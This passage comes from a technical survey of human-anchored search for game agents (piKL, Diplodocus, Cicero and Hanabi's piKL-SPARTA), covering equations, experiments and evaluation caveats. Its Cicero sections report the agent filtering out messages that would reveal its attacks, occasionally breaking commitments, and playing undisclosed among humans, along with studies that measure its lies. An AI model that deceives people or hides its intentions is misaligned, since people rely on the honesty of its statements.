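Jacob and colleagues added the missing penalty to Hedge, a standard algorithm for this kind of repeated adjustment. The result, piKL-hedge, works as follows on each turn:

1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players. An action is a complete set of orders for all of that player's units.
2. Each simulated player picks one of its actions at random, using its current policy.
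3. Each player calculates what every one of its candidate actions would have earned against the six actions that the others picked. A value network trained on human games estimates these scores from the position that would follow.
4. Each player updates its policy, and the simulation returns to the second step.
5. After 512 rounds, the agent averages its own policies from all the rounds and uses the average to choose its real orders.

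The update in the fourth step makes the probability of action a proportional to

exp{ [V(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / [λ + 1/(ηt)] },

where V(a) is the action's average value so far, t is the number of rounds and η is a learning rate. In early rounds, 1/(ηt) is large, which keeps the policy spread across many actions while the averages are still unreliable. Later, this term becomes negligible, and the formula approaches τ(a) exp(V(a)/λ). This has the same form as the solution for a single decision, with V(a) in place of the Q-value. If lambda is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary Hedge.

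The penalty also applies to the simulated opponents, so the agent prepares for opponents who try to do well but keep some human habits. A small penalty could therefore improve the agent's score against human-like players by making its predictions about them more accurate.

The search looks only one turn ahead and uses the value network to estimate the outcome from there. The team compared piKL-hedge with two agents that used the same networks without a penalty: HedgeBot, which runs ordinary Hedge, and RMBot, which runs a similar algorithm, regret matching. Both still choose from actions that are likely under the clone. The comparison therefore measures the penalty's effect among fairly human actions, and understates the difference between human play and unrestricted search.

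### The two theorems

The first theorem limits how far the agent's average policy can move from the anchor. After T rounds,

KL(average policy, τ) ≤ (R/T + D) / λ,

where D is an upper bound on the possible rewards and R is the player's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned, penalty included, by using the best single policy throughout. With a suitable learning rate, R/T goes to zero and the limit becomes D/λ. This holds for any number of players.

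Diplomacy scores range from 0 to 1, so D is 1 and a lambda of 0.1 gives a limit of 10. That is loose enough to let an agent always choose an action that the clone would choose once in 22,000 times. At a lambda of 0.001 the limit is 1,000, which in practice excludes nothing. The theorem shows that raising lambda tightens the limit, but only experiments can show how closely the agent resembles people at a given setting.

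The second theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players use piKL-hedge, their average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. A player who then changes policy alone can gain at most λ ln(1/τ), the limit from the previous section, where τ is the probability the anchor gives its rarest action. If τ is one in a thousand, the possible gain is at most 0.69 when λ is 0.1 and 0.007 when λ is 0.001. The team illustrated the trade-off in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. A larger λ kept the policy closer to the anchor but made it easier to exploit.

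This guarantee does not extend to Diplomacy. The paper's introduction claims that piKL-hedge converges to an equilibrium and doesn't restrict that claim to two players, but the proof about average policies covers only two-player games. In Diplomacy, which has seven players, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions in which no player can gain by ignoring the distribution and committing in advance to one fixed action. Such an equilibrium may require the players' choices to be correlated, but in a real game each player chooses separately.

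Even an exact equilibrium would guarantee little in a seven-player game, because the other six players may be playing a different one. Neither theorem shows which equilibrium the agent will reach or how well it will score with people who never ran the algorithm.

### What the penalty costs in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues measured prediction accuracy on 226 games between people, counting the order for each unit separately. To measure strength, they had one agent play against six copies of the clone, in 700 games for each setting. They also ran games with all seven seats filled at random from a pool of eight agents: piKL-hedge, RMBot, the clone and five agents from earlier work, some of which imitate people. Each value of lambda had its own pool, so the last column below shows RMBot's score in the same games.

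| Lambda | Score against six clones | Score in the mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 (HedgeBot) | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At a lambda of 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored more than 1.4 times what a seventh clone would have. At 0.001, it beat the unregularized agents by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, according to the team. The table shows a lead of 6.2 points over HedgeBot, with a standard error of about 2.4, so a small penalty probably improved play against the clones.

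Agents from earlier self-play training were much worse at predicting people's orders. DORA, which learned without human data, matched 29.1% of them. HumanDNVI-NPU matched 37.8%, even though its training started from a policy learned from people.

The evidence from the mixed pool is weaker. With lambda at 0.001, piKL-hedge scored 32.9%, RMBot 31.3% and the clone 7.9%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. piKL-hedge led RMBot by 1.6 points at this setting and did not lead at any of the other four values of lambda. The result is consistent with a small benefit or with none, but it does suggest that an agent can move closer to human play without becoming noticeably weaker.

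In Diplomacy, the agent with a lambda of 0.1 matched the clone's accuracy but earned less than half of RMBot's score in its pool. Jacob and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy over the clone at any setting. In chess and Go, by contrast, search made the clone both much stronger and slightly more accurate.

### Predicting people and coordinating with them

No person played any of these agents. The chess and Go experiments used recorded human moves and games between programs. They could not have tested coordination, because the two players want opposite results and don't need to agree on a convention. They do show that an agent can become much stronger than a clone while choosing human moves about as often as the clone does, which would be useful in a partner.

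Diplomacy is closer to the problem, but even there, accuracy doesn't reliably show how well an agent cooperates. Suppose an ally is about to attack a region and needs support from one of the agent's units. If the agent matches the recorded human orders in nine cases out of ten but supports an attack on the wrong region, its accuracy is 90% and the joint attack fails. Another agent might have lower accuracy because several of its orders differ from the recorded ones, yet support the right attack.

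The scores against clones have a different weakness, since an agent can earn them by exploiting the clone's mistakes. BRBot, an earlier agent that looks for the best response to a clone, scored 69.3% against six copies of a clone but 11.1%, below an equal share, against six copies of SearchBot. The mixed pool reduces this problem because it contains several kinds of agent. But a player can raise its Diplomacy score by working well with a neighbor or by betraying one at the right moment, so the score doesn't distinguish cooperation from successful competition.

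There is also evidence that an agent can do well against people without predicting them accurately. SearchBot had no penalty, and Jacob and colleagues found that its kind of search greatly reduced accuracy in predicting human moves. Gray and colleagues still concluded that SearchBot played at human level, after obtaining a Ghost-Rating for it, a measure of strength for Diplomacy players, and recruiting two people to try to exploit it. This result shows that an agent can compete without the additional penalty, but not that it can do without human data, since SearchBot chose from actions proposed by a clone.

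Jacob and colleagues describe the purpose of their piKL paper more cautiously in the published version than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they warned that self-play can produce policies that people find hard to "understand and coordinate with". In the 2022 abstract, they present the task as accurately modeling strong human players and say only that self-play policies may differ markedly from human behavior, a narrower claim that their experiments support much better.

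A later chess experiment tested the claim about strength in games against people. Zhang and colleagues combined Allie's human-trained networks with tree search and let the program search longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. More playouts reduce lambda, so the longer searches also weakened the influence of the human prior. The study covered 7,483 online games with 2,412 people and compared several versions of Allie with Maia. With the adaptive search, Allie's strength differed from that of its opponents by an average of 49 Elo points, across ratings from 1000 to 2600. This is good evidence that search can bring a clone up to the level of the people it imitates. But people played only against Allie, so the study did not test whether they would find it easier to work with than an agent trained by self-play.

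## Diplomacy against people: the agents Diplodocus and Cicero

Much of the team behind piKL later built two agents that played Diplomacy with people. Diplodocus plays the no-press version, and Cicero plays the full game, in which players negotiate in writing before each turn. Both agents stay close to human play during training as well as search.

### Why starting from a human clone is not enough

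Bakhtin and colleagues based Diplodocus on the training method of DORA, an earlier agent that learned without human data. DORA has a policy network that proposes actions and a value network that estimates each player's final score. On every turn of a self-play game, it searches one turn ahead, much as SearchBot does, and finds a near-equilibrium policy for each player. Training then moves the policy network toward the policies found by the search and the value network toward the expected scores it computes. The updated networks guide the search in later games.

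DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the seven-player game, it plays very well with copies of itself but poorly with other agents. Two such agents, equally well trained, can each look very weak in a game full of copies of the other because they have learned incompatible equilibria.

A variant called DNVI starts from networks trained on human games instead of randomly initialized ones. This improves its play with human-like agents, but these initial networks directly shape only the first searches. Each later search selects, from the actions the policy network proposes, those that do best in self-play. The network then learns to propose the selected actions, and no step in this loop keeps it close to human play.

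The value network also drifts, because it learns from games in which all seven players share the new habits. It may overrate a position that is good only if a neighbor makes a move no person would consider.

Another variant, DNVI-NPU, uses the clone to propose actions throughout self-play and updates only the value network that guides the search. This limits the drift, but the search can still favor the clone's least human proposals.

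### Simulated players with different lambdas

Diplodocus uses a search algorithm, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). It works like piKL-hedge, except that the simulated players no longer share a single lambda. In each round of the search, every player draws a lambda at random from a fixed distribution and uses it to calculate a policy. A high lambda represents a player who sticks to common human moves, and a low one represents a player who looks harder for the best move.

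The mixture lets the search allow for an occasional serious mistake without assuming that people make small ones constantly. Suppose people choose two actions equally often, but one is worth 0.1 more on Diplomacy's scale from 0 to 1. Once the search has settled, a player with a lambda of 0.1 picks the worse action 27% of the time, and a player with a lambda of 0.01 or less almost never does. If the search draws evenly from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the worse action comes up 6.7% of the time, the same as with a single lambda of 0.038. But if the worse action is worth 0.3 less instead of 0.1 less, it comes up 1.2% of the time with the mixture and 0.04% with the single lambda.

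The agent also uses a different lambda for its own move than the ones it assumes for everyone else. Depending on these two choices, the same search can produce several familiar policies:

| Lambda assumed for the players | Lambda for the agent's own move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | The human clone |
| Very large | Zero | A best response to the clone |
| Zero | Zero | An equilibrium of the original game |
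| A mixture of small and large values | Small | Diplodocus |

With a single shared lambda, piKL can only move between the clone and an equilibrium. DiL-piKL can also move toward a best response, which an agent needs in order to play better than partners who play like people. During the search, the simulated opponents respond as if the agent drew its lambda from the same distribution as everyone else. This is realistic because real opponents don't know that the agent will use a low lambda.

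The agent has less to gain from a plan that only works against a blunder than a pure best response to the clone would, because the mixture includes players who are more careful than the clone.

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that DiL-piKL has low regret when the reward includes the penalty. They also prove that it converges to the unique equilibrium of the regularized game, but again only for two players with opposite interests.

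### Training around a fixed anchor

The team first trained a clone on about 46,000 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the actions of players in the top half of the ratings. Copies of the clone's policy and value networks served as the starting point for self-play, which then repeated these steps:

1. On each turn, the policy network proposes up to 50 actions for each player.
2. DiL-piKL runs for 256 rounds. The value network scores the outcomes, and the original clone serves as the anchor.
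3. The program draws a lambda for each player and plays an action from the matching policy, with some random exploration.
4. The policy network learns to predict the policy for a randomly drawn lambda, and the value network learns to predict the scores that the search expects.
5. The updated networks go back to the first step.

The anchor and the distribution of lambdas never change. If the anchor moved along with the policy, the penalty would only slow the drift.

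Because the program plays with both high and low lambdas, the networks train on positions that arise from ordinary human moves and from stronger ones. The value network also learns what a position is worth when the players continue in a human way but blunder less than the clone. A value network trained on games with the clone's mistakes would underrate stalemate lines, which are defensive positions that hold only if the defender plays accurately.

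Diplodocus has two versions. Diplodocus-Low was trained with lambdas of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Both play with the same settings. The policy network proposes up to 30 actions per player, the search draws lambdas from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the agent chooses its own action with a lambda of 0.0001.

At that setting, if people choose one action a thousand times less often than another, the agent is equally likely to choose either when the rarer action's expected score is only 0.07 percentage points higher. The penalty on the agent's own move therefore does little more than break ties. Human play influences the agent mainly through the actions it considers, its predictions about other players and its estimates of positions.

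The first turn is an exception, because the team wanted Diplodocus to vary its openings the way people do. On that turn, the agent uses a lambda of 0.01 for its own move and assumes values from 0.01 to about 0.32 for the players. The same rare action would then have to be worth 6.9 points more.

### Scores in a pool of programs

To compare the agents, Bakhtin and colleagues filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight baseline programs and the agent under test. They played 1,000 games for each agent. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%, and each figure below has a standard error of about one percentage point.

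| Agent | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play anchored to the clone, lambdas 0.0001 and 0.1 | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to the clone, lambdas 0.01 and 0.1 | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play with the clone proposing actions | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to the clone | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play starting from the clone | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Human games only, with search | 14% |
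| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |

All seven agents used the same network design. Three older programs, which the team tested with their original networks, scored between 6% and 9%.

The two Diplodocus agents lead by far more than chance would explain, but the pool of opponents favored them. All eight baselines relied on human data in some way, and five used DiL-piKL to search, so many opponents behaved much as Diplodocus's own search predicted. Results against this pool can show that Diplodocus works well with human-like programs, but not whether those programs resemble people closely enough.

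### The tournament with people

The team then organized 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Four agents played 50 games each. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts and knew that every game included an agent, but not which player it was. Each turn lasted five minutes. The organizers paid participants by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion.

| Player | Elo rank among 43 | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
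|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | -20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranking includes everyone who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error. The Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country each player started with. Two people had higher average scores than either Diplodocus agent, but one played only two games and the other played only one.

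Bakhtin and colleagues caution that these results do not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly separate it from BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.7 points. Its 14-point lead over DORA is almost three standard errors, which is much more convincing. Conditions also changed during the tournament, because the contractor running it ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

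The tournament provides good evidence that an agent built with human data can do much better with people than one trained from scratch, but little evidence that DiL-piKL works better with people than a best response to a clone.

Three Diplomacy experts then judged the agents from game records. Each expert studied seven games by each agent, one per starting country, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low for both, and the third chose Diplodocus-High.

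The experts disagreed sharply about the details. The expert who preferred Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and a poor cooperator. One who preferred Diplodocus-Low said Diplodocus-High was the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed to play only for itself. Each expert saw different games, so some of the disagreement may come from the games rather than taste.

The experts' comments on the other agents help explain the scores. One expert thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do, and described a game in which it repeatedly seemed to expect a neighbor not to attack. BRBot constantly offered support to other players, sometimes with orders that made no sense or invited them to take its own supply centers. The same expert noted that offering to work with everyone communicates nothing. Such offers may have worked on the clone in training.

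### Which comparison isolates the human penalty

The tournament cannot show what the penalty contributed, because no agent in it started from human play and then trained without a penalty. DORA used no human data, so it differed from Diplodocus in its starting networks as well as in its training and search. BRBot trained with the clone as its partner.

DNVI is that agent, and Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with Diplodocus-High in a separate experiment. Both started from the clone. The researchers gave every agent the same search settings, so that only the training of the networks differed. They measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, and how often its policy network predicted the orders in about 630 human games that the clone had not seen.

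As training continued, DNVI and DORA moved away from human play and did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both measures. Diplodocus-High raised its score considerably and kept its prediction accuracy high. This is the best evidence that the penalty prevents drift, and that preventing drift helps with human-like partners. However, the partners were programs, and the test doesn't perfectly isolate the penalty, because DNVI's training search used regret matching while Diplodocus used a form of Hedge.

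A second experiment varied the search instead. Switching from Hedge to DiL-piKL made little difference to the score in the pool when the networks were trained only on human games, but it helped a great deal when they came from Diplodocus's own training. Most of the benefit therefore depends on using the penalty during training, when it can shape the value network, rather than only adding it to the search afterward.

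These gains have no obvious drawback. Seven copies of any Diplomacy agent playing each other average 14.3%, so the agent's self-play score cannot fall. Training with a minimum lambda of 0.01 instead of 0.0001 also made no clear difference, as the two versions scored within a point of each other in the pool and in the tournament.

### How messages change Cicero's anchor

The rules of full Diplomacy don't require players to keep the promises they write to each other. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) introduced Cicero, which combines the same kind of search with a language model. The team had 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. The 40,408 games that included messages contained about 12.9 million of them.

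Cicero's anchor is a language model that predicts every player's orders from the position, the recent moves and Cicero's conversations. If England writes that it will withdraw a fleet, the anchor gives the withdrawal a higher probability. The search then adjusts this prediction according to what England would gain by keeping its word or breaking it. Cicero has no separate test for lies when it plans. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used a reward model from Cicero to build one that identifies proposals where deception is likely.

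In one example from the paper, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. The team gave it three different replies in the same position:

- England agrees to withdraw if Cicero moves its fleet back. Cicero expects the withdrawal with 85% probability, moves its fleet back and begins to move its armies away from the coast.
- England refuses, saying that it cannot trust Cicero. Cicero expects an attack with about 90% probability, attacks with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast.
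- England agrees to withdraw, but only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero moves its fleet back but keeps the armies where they can defend, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

A clone that had learned to agree to friendly proposals might have accepted the third offer. The search rejected it because the expected loss outweighed the anchor's pull toward agreement.

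Like Diplodocus, Cicero models other players as more human than itself. The supplement to the Cicero paper gives six lambdas for the simulated players, spaced from 0.001 to 0.3, which the program scales according to how uncertain the position's outcome is. Before scaling, at the lowest lambda, an order that the anchor makes a hundred times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its expected score is 0.005 higher. At the highest lambda, its expected score would have to be 1.4 higher, which is impossible because scores run from 0 to 1. The simulated players therefore range from those that follow their interests almost regardless of the conversation to those that do what it suggests almost regardless of their interests.

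For its own orders, Cicero takes the action with the best score after the penalty, using a lambda of 0.003. At that setting, the anchor's hundred-to-one preference for an action can make up for a score that is 1.4 percentage points lower. Cicero therefore usually acts in line with what it has said when the alternatives are about equally good, and departs from it when another action is clearly better.

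Cicero also has to account for private conversations it can't see. For example, Germany might have agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero doesn't know which, but the two players' orders will probably match. If it predicted each player separately, with both regions equally likely, it would expect a mismatch half the time. To avoid this, Cicero searches with one other player at a time, then reweights combinations of the resulting predictions so that orders people tend to coordinate are more likely to appear together.

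Cicero learned these patterns in self-play without messages, since simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The anchor for this training was a clone that predicts all seven players' orders jointly, so it already reflected how conversation affects people's moves. The resulting value network did better than Diplodocus's method with agents that coordinated their orders, but worse with agents that acted independently. The value of a position depends on how the other players behave, and the anchor determines how the agent expects them to behave.

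### From intended moves to messages

The search also controls what Cicero writes. Its dialogue model receives an "intent", a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might generate a message requesting that support.

To train this connection, the team needed to know which moves each human message was about. The orders that players eventually gave were unreliable labels, because people lie or change their minds. The team therefore trained a separate model on turns where players seemed truthful, and used it to predict what the two players would do if the conversation ended with each message. They also inserted an artificial agreement at the end of the conversation to make the prediction clearer. On 194 test messages, the resulting labels matched the message's content 97% of the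 time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

During a game, the intent for the current turn consists of the action Cicero plans to take and an action for the other player. Cicero selects the other player's action by choosing, among those the player is reasonably likely to take, the one that would help Cicero most. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

Experts judged unfiltered messages for 126 game situations. When the model was given intents, 93% of its messages were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% for a model given only the game and the conversation, and 76% for one given only the conversation. The experts rated 37%, 29% and 21% of the messages as notably good, respectively.

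Cicero is easier to coordinate with when it states its real plans, but doing so could warn a player it is about to attack. A filter estimates how each message would affect the other players' actions and blocks messages that would lower the value of Cicero's plan. Cicero is therefore honest mostly in the sense that its messages describe its current plan. It can still stay silent about an attack or change its plan after sending a message.

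### Cicero in a human league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league with five-minute turns. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

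The participants didn't know they were playing with an agent. One person mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody in the league identified Cicero. The team kept its presence secret partly because players in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to find the agent so they could attack it. The score therefore measures how well Cicero does with people who believe it is human.

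The supplement includes a more direct check of coordination. It measures how often Cicero and other players effectively supported each other under three sets of orders: Cicero's final orders, the orders it had planned before anyone wrote a message, and the orders of a strong no-press agent that ignored the conversation. Cicero's final orders were better coordinated than the other two sets, so letting the messages change the anchor helped. Pairs of people still coordinated better than Cicero did with people.

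The human penalty's contribution is harder to determine. Against six agents that imitated people, Cicero's average score was 32.0%. It fell to 25.8% when the researchers replaced Cicero's self-play networks with a value network trained only on human games. This drop shows that adding self-play to human data helped. The evidence for keeping self-play close to human data comes from comparing DNVI with Diplodocus.

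These simulated games were also a poor test of communication. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so an agent could improve its score just by writing more. Removing the intents or some filters did not lower the score and sometimes raised it, because more messages got through. When the opponents were copies of Cicero, writing more made almost no difference.

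### Later tests of Cicero's communication

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined how much of Cicero's success came from communication. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the participants knew they were playing with a computer. Before each negotiation, they entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked their own lies and any messages from others that they believed were lies.

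Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. That is a strong result, but copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. Each copy also had other copies to work with that played the same way. The league is better evidence of how well a single Cicero plays among people.

The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient carried it out and had not already planned to. 21.1% of people's suggestions to other people were persuasive, compared with 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions to people and 8.6% of people's suggestions to Cicero.

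Cicero's design probably explains part of this gap. It mostly suggests actions that the other player is already likely to take, and a suggestion that matches someone's existing plan doesn't count as persuasion under this definition. The low rate shows that Cicero rarely changed people's plans, but its messages may still have helped players coordinate by assuring them that their orders would fit together.

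The evidence about honesty is mixed. Participants thought that 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people. But an automatic detector found that Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to one another in 1.5% of theirs. The detector was unreliable, since only about half of the broken commitments it reported were real. People were also bad at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people. Some of their suspicion of Cicero may have come from its errors. In a test game described in the supplement, it suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to the move.

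People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to people, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. About 5.3% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that participants expected Cicero not to hold grudges. That would be reasonable, because Cicero plans its conversations only around the current turn's actions and does not consider how they affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

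The participants also became better at identifying Cicero. Their average F-score, which combines the share of their accusations that were right with the share of the bots they found, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The final score may be less impressive than it sounds, because if the score counts Cicero as the target, a person who labeled everyone else a bot would get 0.80 in a game with three people and four copies of Cicero. The improvement over time, and the higher scores of people who had encountered Cicero before, are better evidence that people could recognize it by its behavior.

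Another experiment used 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats. Three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages in each game were either Cicero's normal ones, only those about moves, or random ones from old games. The best condition yielded only 0.2 more supply centers than random messages, with a 95% interval from -0.5 to 0.9, while starting as France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy rather than communication. But the copies already share a way of playing, so they depend less on messages than strangers do, and the experiment can't show how much the messages matter with people.

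Cicero's messages probably fall furthest short in building trust. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) separates messages about moves from messages that build rapport. Cicero's intents cover only moves, so its planning cannot specify a message meant to win someone's trust. The dialogue model can imitate such messages from human games, but the search cannot determine when one would be worth sending.

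## Hanabi with a large record of human games

In Hanabi, both players receive the same score, so the result of a game with a person depends directly on how well the pair coordinates, whereas a Diplomacy score mixes cooperation with competition. Researchers also had more human play to learn from, about 240,000 games compared with 46,000 for Diplodocus. They used these games first to add search to a clone, and then to build piKL3, which they tested with people in two trials.

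### The rules, and why hints need conventions

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The team tries to build a stack in each color, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

- Play a card. If it isn't the next card that its stack needs, the team loses one of three lives.
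- Discard a card to regain a hint token.
- Spend a hint token to name a color or a rank and point out every matching card in the partner's hand.

The team starts with eight tokens and also regains one when it completes a stack. Players replace the cards they play or discard until the deck runs out, and then each takes one more turn. If the team loses all three lives, the game ends immediately, and the team scores zero in the experiments below.

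A team that reaches 25 points can give at most 29 hints: eight from the start, four for the stacks it completes before the last one, and 17 for discards, the most the deck allows. Giving the color and rank of each of the 25 cards separately would take 50 hints. One hint can cover several cards, and players don't always need both facts, but they often have to play a card before the hints have fully identified it.

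Suppose on the first turn, Alice names red and points to one of Bob's cards. Only three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Bob can see no other red card, the chance that he can play this one is 30% based on the hint's literal content alone. Many people would play it anyway, because they assume Alice wouldn't use a hint token on a card he can't play yet. Another pair could use the same hint to mean "keep this card for later". Both conventions can work, but if Alice means the second and Bob follows the first, the team will probably lose a life.

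Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far people go beyond the literal content of hints. For each card played in 425 games between people, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. This probability averaged about 31%, but only 5.3% of the cards failed. If the players had chosen the card with the lowest calculated risk on the same turns, 15.6% would have failed. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce such a gap, so it doesn't prove that the players shared a convention. The games come from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, and casual players probably rely on conventions less.

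In another dataset, people played with one of three agents. Two chose hints by reasoning about intent, while the third, called Outer, did not. Judged only by the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had a similar risk of failing with all three agents, at 38% to 41%. But 34.4% of the cards people played with Outer failed, compared with 14.4% with the agent whose partners failed least. People probably treated Outer's hints as recommendations to play when the hints only gave information.

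Agents can find some human conventions without human data. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, examined agents trained with off-belief learning. Agents at the fifth level of this training often played a card right after receiving a color hint about it. Based on the hints' literal meaning alone, 41.1% of those plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did.

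The same agents almost never used a finesse, in which a player gives a hint about one card to get their partner to play a different card from an agreed position in the hand. People made 193 plays that fit this pattern. Judging only by the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Conventions also vary between groups of people. For example, Hu and Sadigh train agents in two common human styles, one based on color hints and the other on rank hints.

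### A clone with interchangeable colors

Jacob and colleagues obtained 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They set aside 1,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing, and trained a clone on the rest. People averaged 15.88 points in the training games.

Each time the training program used a game, it relabeled the five colors at random, making the same changes to the cards the players saw and the hints they gave. Five colors allow 120 relabelings, so the clone rarely trained on the same version of a game twice. Earlier experiments had shown that this greatly reduces overfitting.

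Shuffling the colors also limits which conventions the clone can learn. Colors are interchangeable in the rules of Hanabi, and shuffling makes them interchangeable in the data too. Suppose a few pairs of players had agreed that "red" means "discard your oldest card". Shuffling would spread examples of this habit across all five colors, where ordinary color hints would outnumber them. The clone could still learn to play a card after a color hint about it, because that habit doesn't depend on which color the partner names. It could also learn habits that involve ranks, timing or the order of cards in the hand, because shuffling the colors doesn't change these.

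Other-play uses the same relabeling to stop self-play agents from inventing color codes, but the agents have to find all their other conventions by themselves. Here, those other conventions come from human games. The relabeling should do little harm as long as people don't attach special meanings to particular colors.

### Adding search to the clone

A Hanabi player has to plan without knowing its own hand. Jacob and colleagues adapted a search method called SPARTA, which handles this by considering many possible hands. Their version, piKL-SPARTA, chooses an action as follows:

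1. A neural network guesses the player's hand, one card at a time. The network learned to do this from games that the clone played with itself.
2. For each legal action, the program samples many such hands and plays out the rest of the game, with the clone making all later decisions for both players.
3. The average score of these simulated games gives the action's Q-value.
4. The program multiplies the clone's probability for each action by exp(Q/λ), which gives the policy π\* from the single-decision formula.

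The original SPARTA calculates exactly which hands are consistent with the partner's past moves, assuming the partner follows a known policy. This fails when a person makes a move the policy never would, because no hand is then consistent with the moves, whereas the neural network still gives an estimate.

The table below shows how lambda affected prediction accuracy on the test games and the average score in 4,000 games where both players used search. In one set of games, the players sampled their actions from their policies, and in the other they always took the most probable action.

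| Lambda | Prediction accuracy | Self-play score, random draws | Self-play score, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 63.63% | 8.81 | 19.72 |
| 10 | 63.68% | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| 5 | 63.50% | 18.65 | 22.36 |
| 2 | 62.44% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 1 | 60.22% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 0.5 | 56.04% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 0 | 25.30% | 20.23 | 19.98 |

At a lambda of 10, search predicted human moves as well as the clone did and scored much higher. A lambda of 10 is very large for a game with 25 points. If people choose one action twice as often as another, the less popular one has to be worth 6.9 points more to become equally likely. But losing the last life can take 15 points or more off a team's score, and search makes a 15-point mistake about 4.5 times less likely relative to a sound move. Jacob and colleagues looked at the games and found that search was particularly good at preventing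 such disasters, while the players kept the clone's signaling conventions.

The bottom two rows show how much tie-breaking matters. Without a penalty, search matched only a quarter of people's moves. A lambda of 0.5 more than doubled this, even though a tenfold difference in popularity is then worth only 1.15 points. In many of the decisions where search without a penalty departed from human play, the human move must therefore have been nearly as good. Noise probably caused some of these departures. The program ran 10,000 simulated games per decision, or at least 500 for each action. If their scores varied by about 4 points, each Q-value would have an error of about 0.2, and search without a penalty would often choose between close actions at random.

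The penalty also raised the score. Each player's search assumed that its partner would follow the clone, which is approximately true if the partner stays close to the clone. With no penalty and greedy play, two searching players scored 19.98, while one searching player paired with a clone scored 22.78. At a lambda of 0.5, the scores were 23.72 and 23.07, respectively. Staying close to the same clone can therefore help two agents predict each other even when no person is involved. The penalty probably also helped by keeping the game near the clone's usual play, where the network that guesses hands is more reliable.

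These experiments also show that agents can score almost equally with a clone yet differ widely in how closely they resemble people. With a clone as partner and greedy play, unregularized search scored 22.78 and search with a lambda of 1 scored 22.76, but the first matched 25% of human moves and the second 60%. Jacob and colleagues did not test any of these agents with people.

### How piKL3 works

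Hu and colleagues introduced piKL3 in 2022, using the same kind of data and a clone with the same accuracy. It uses regularization in three places, each with a different lambda:

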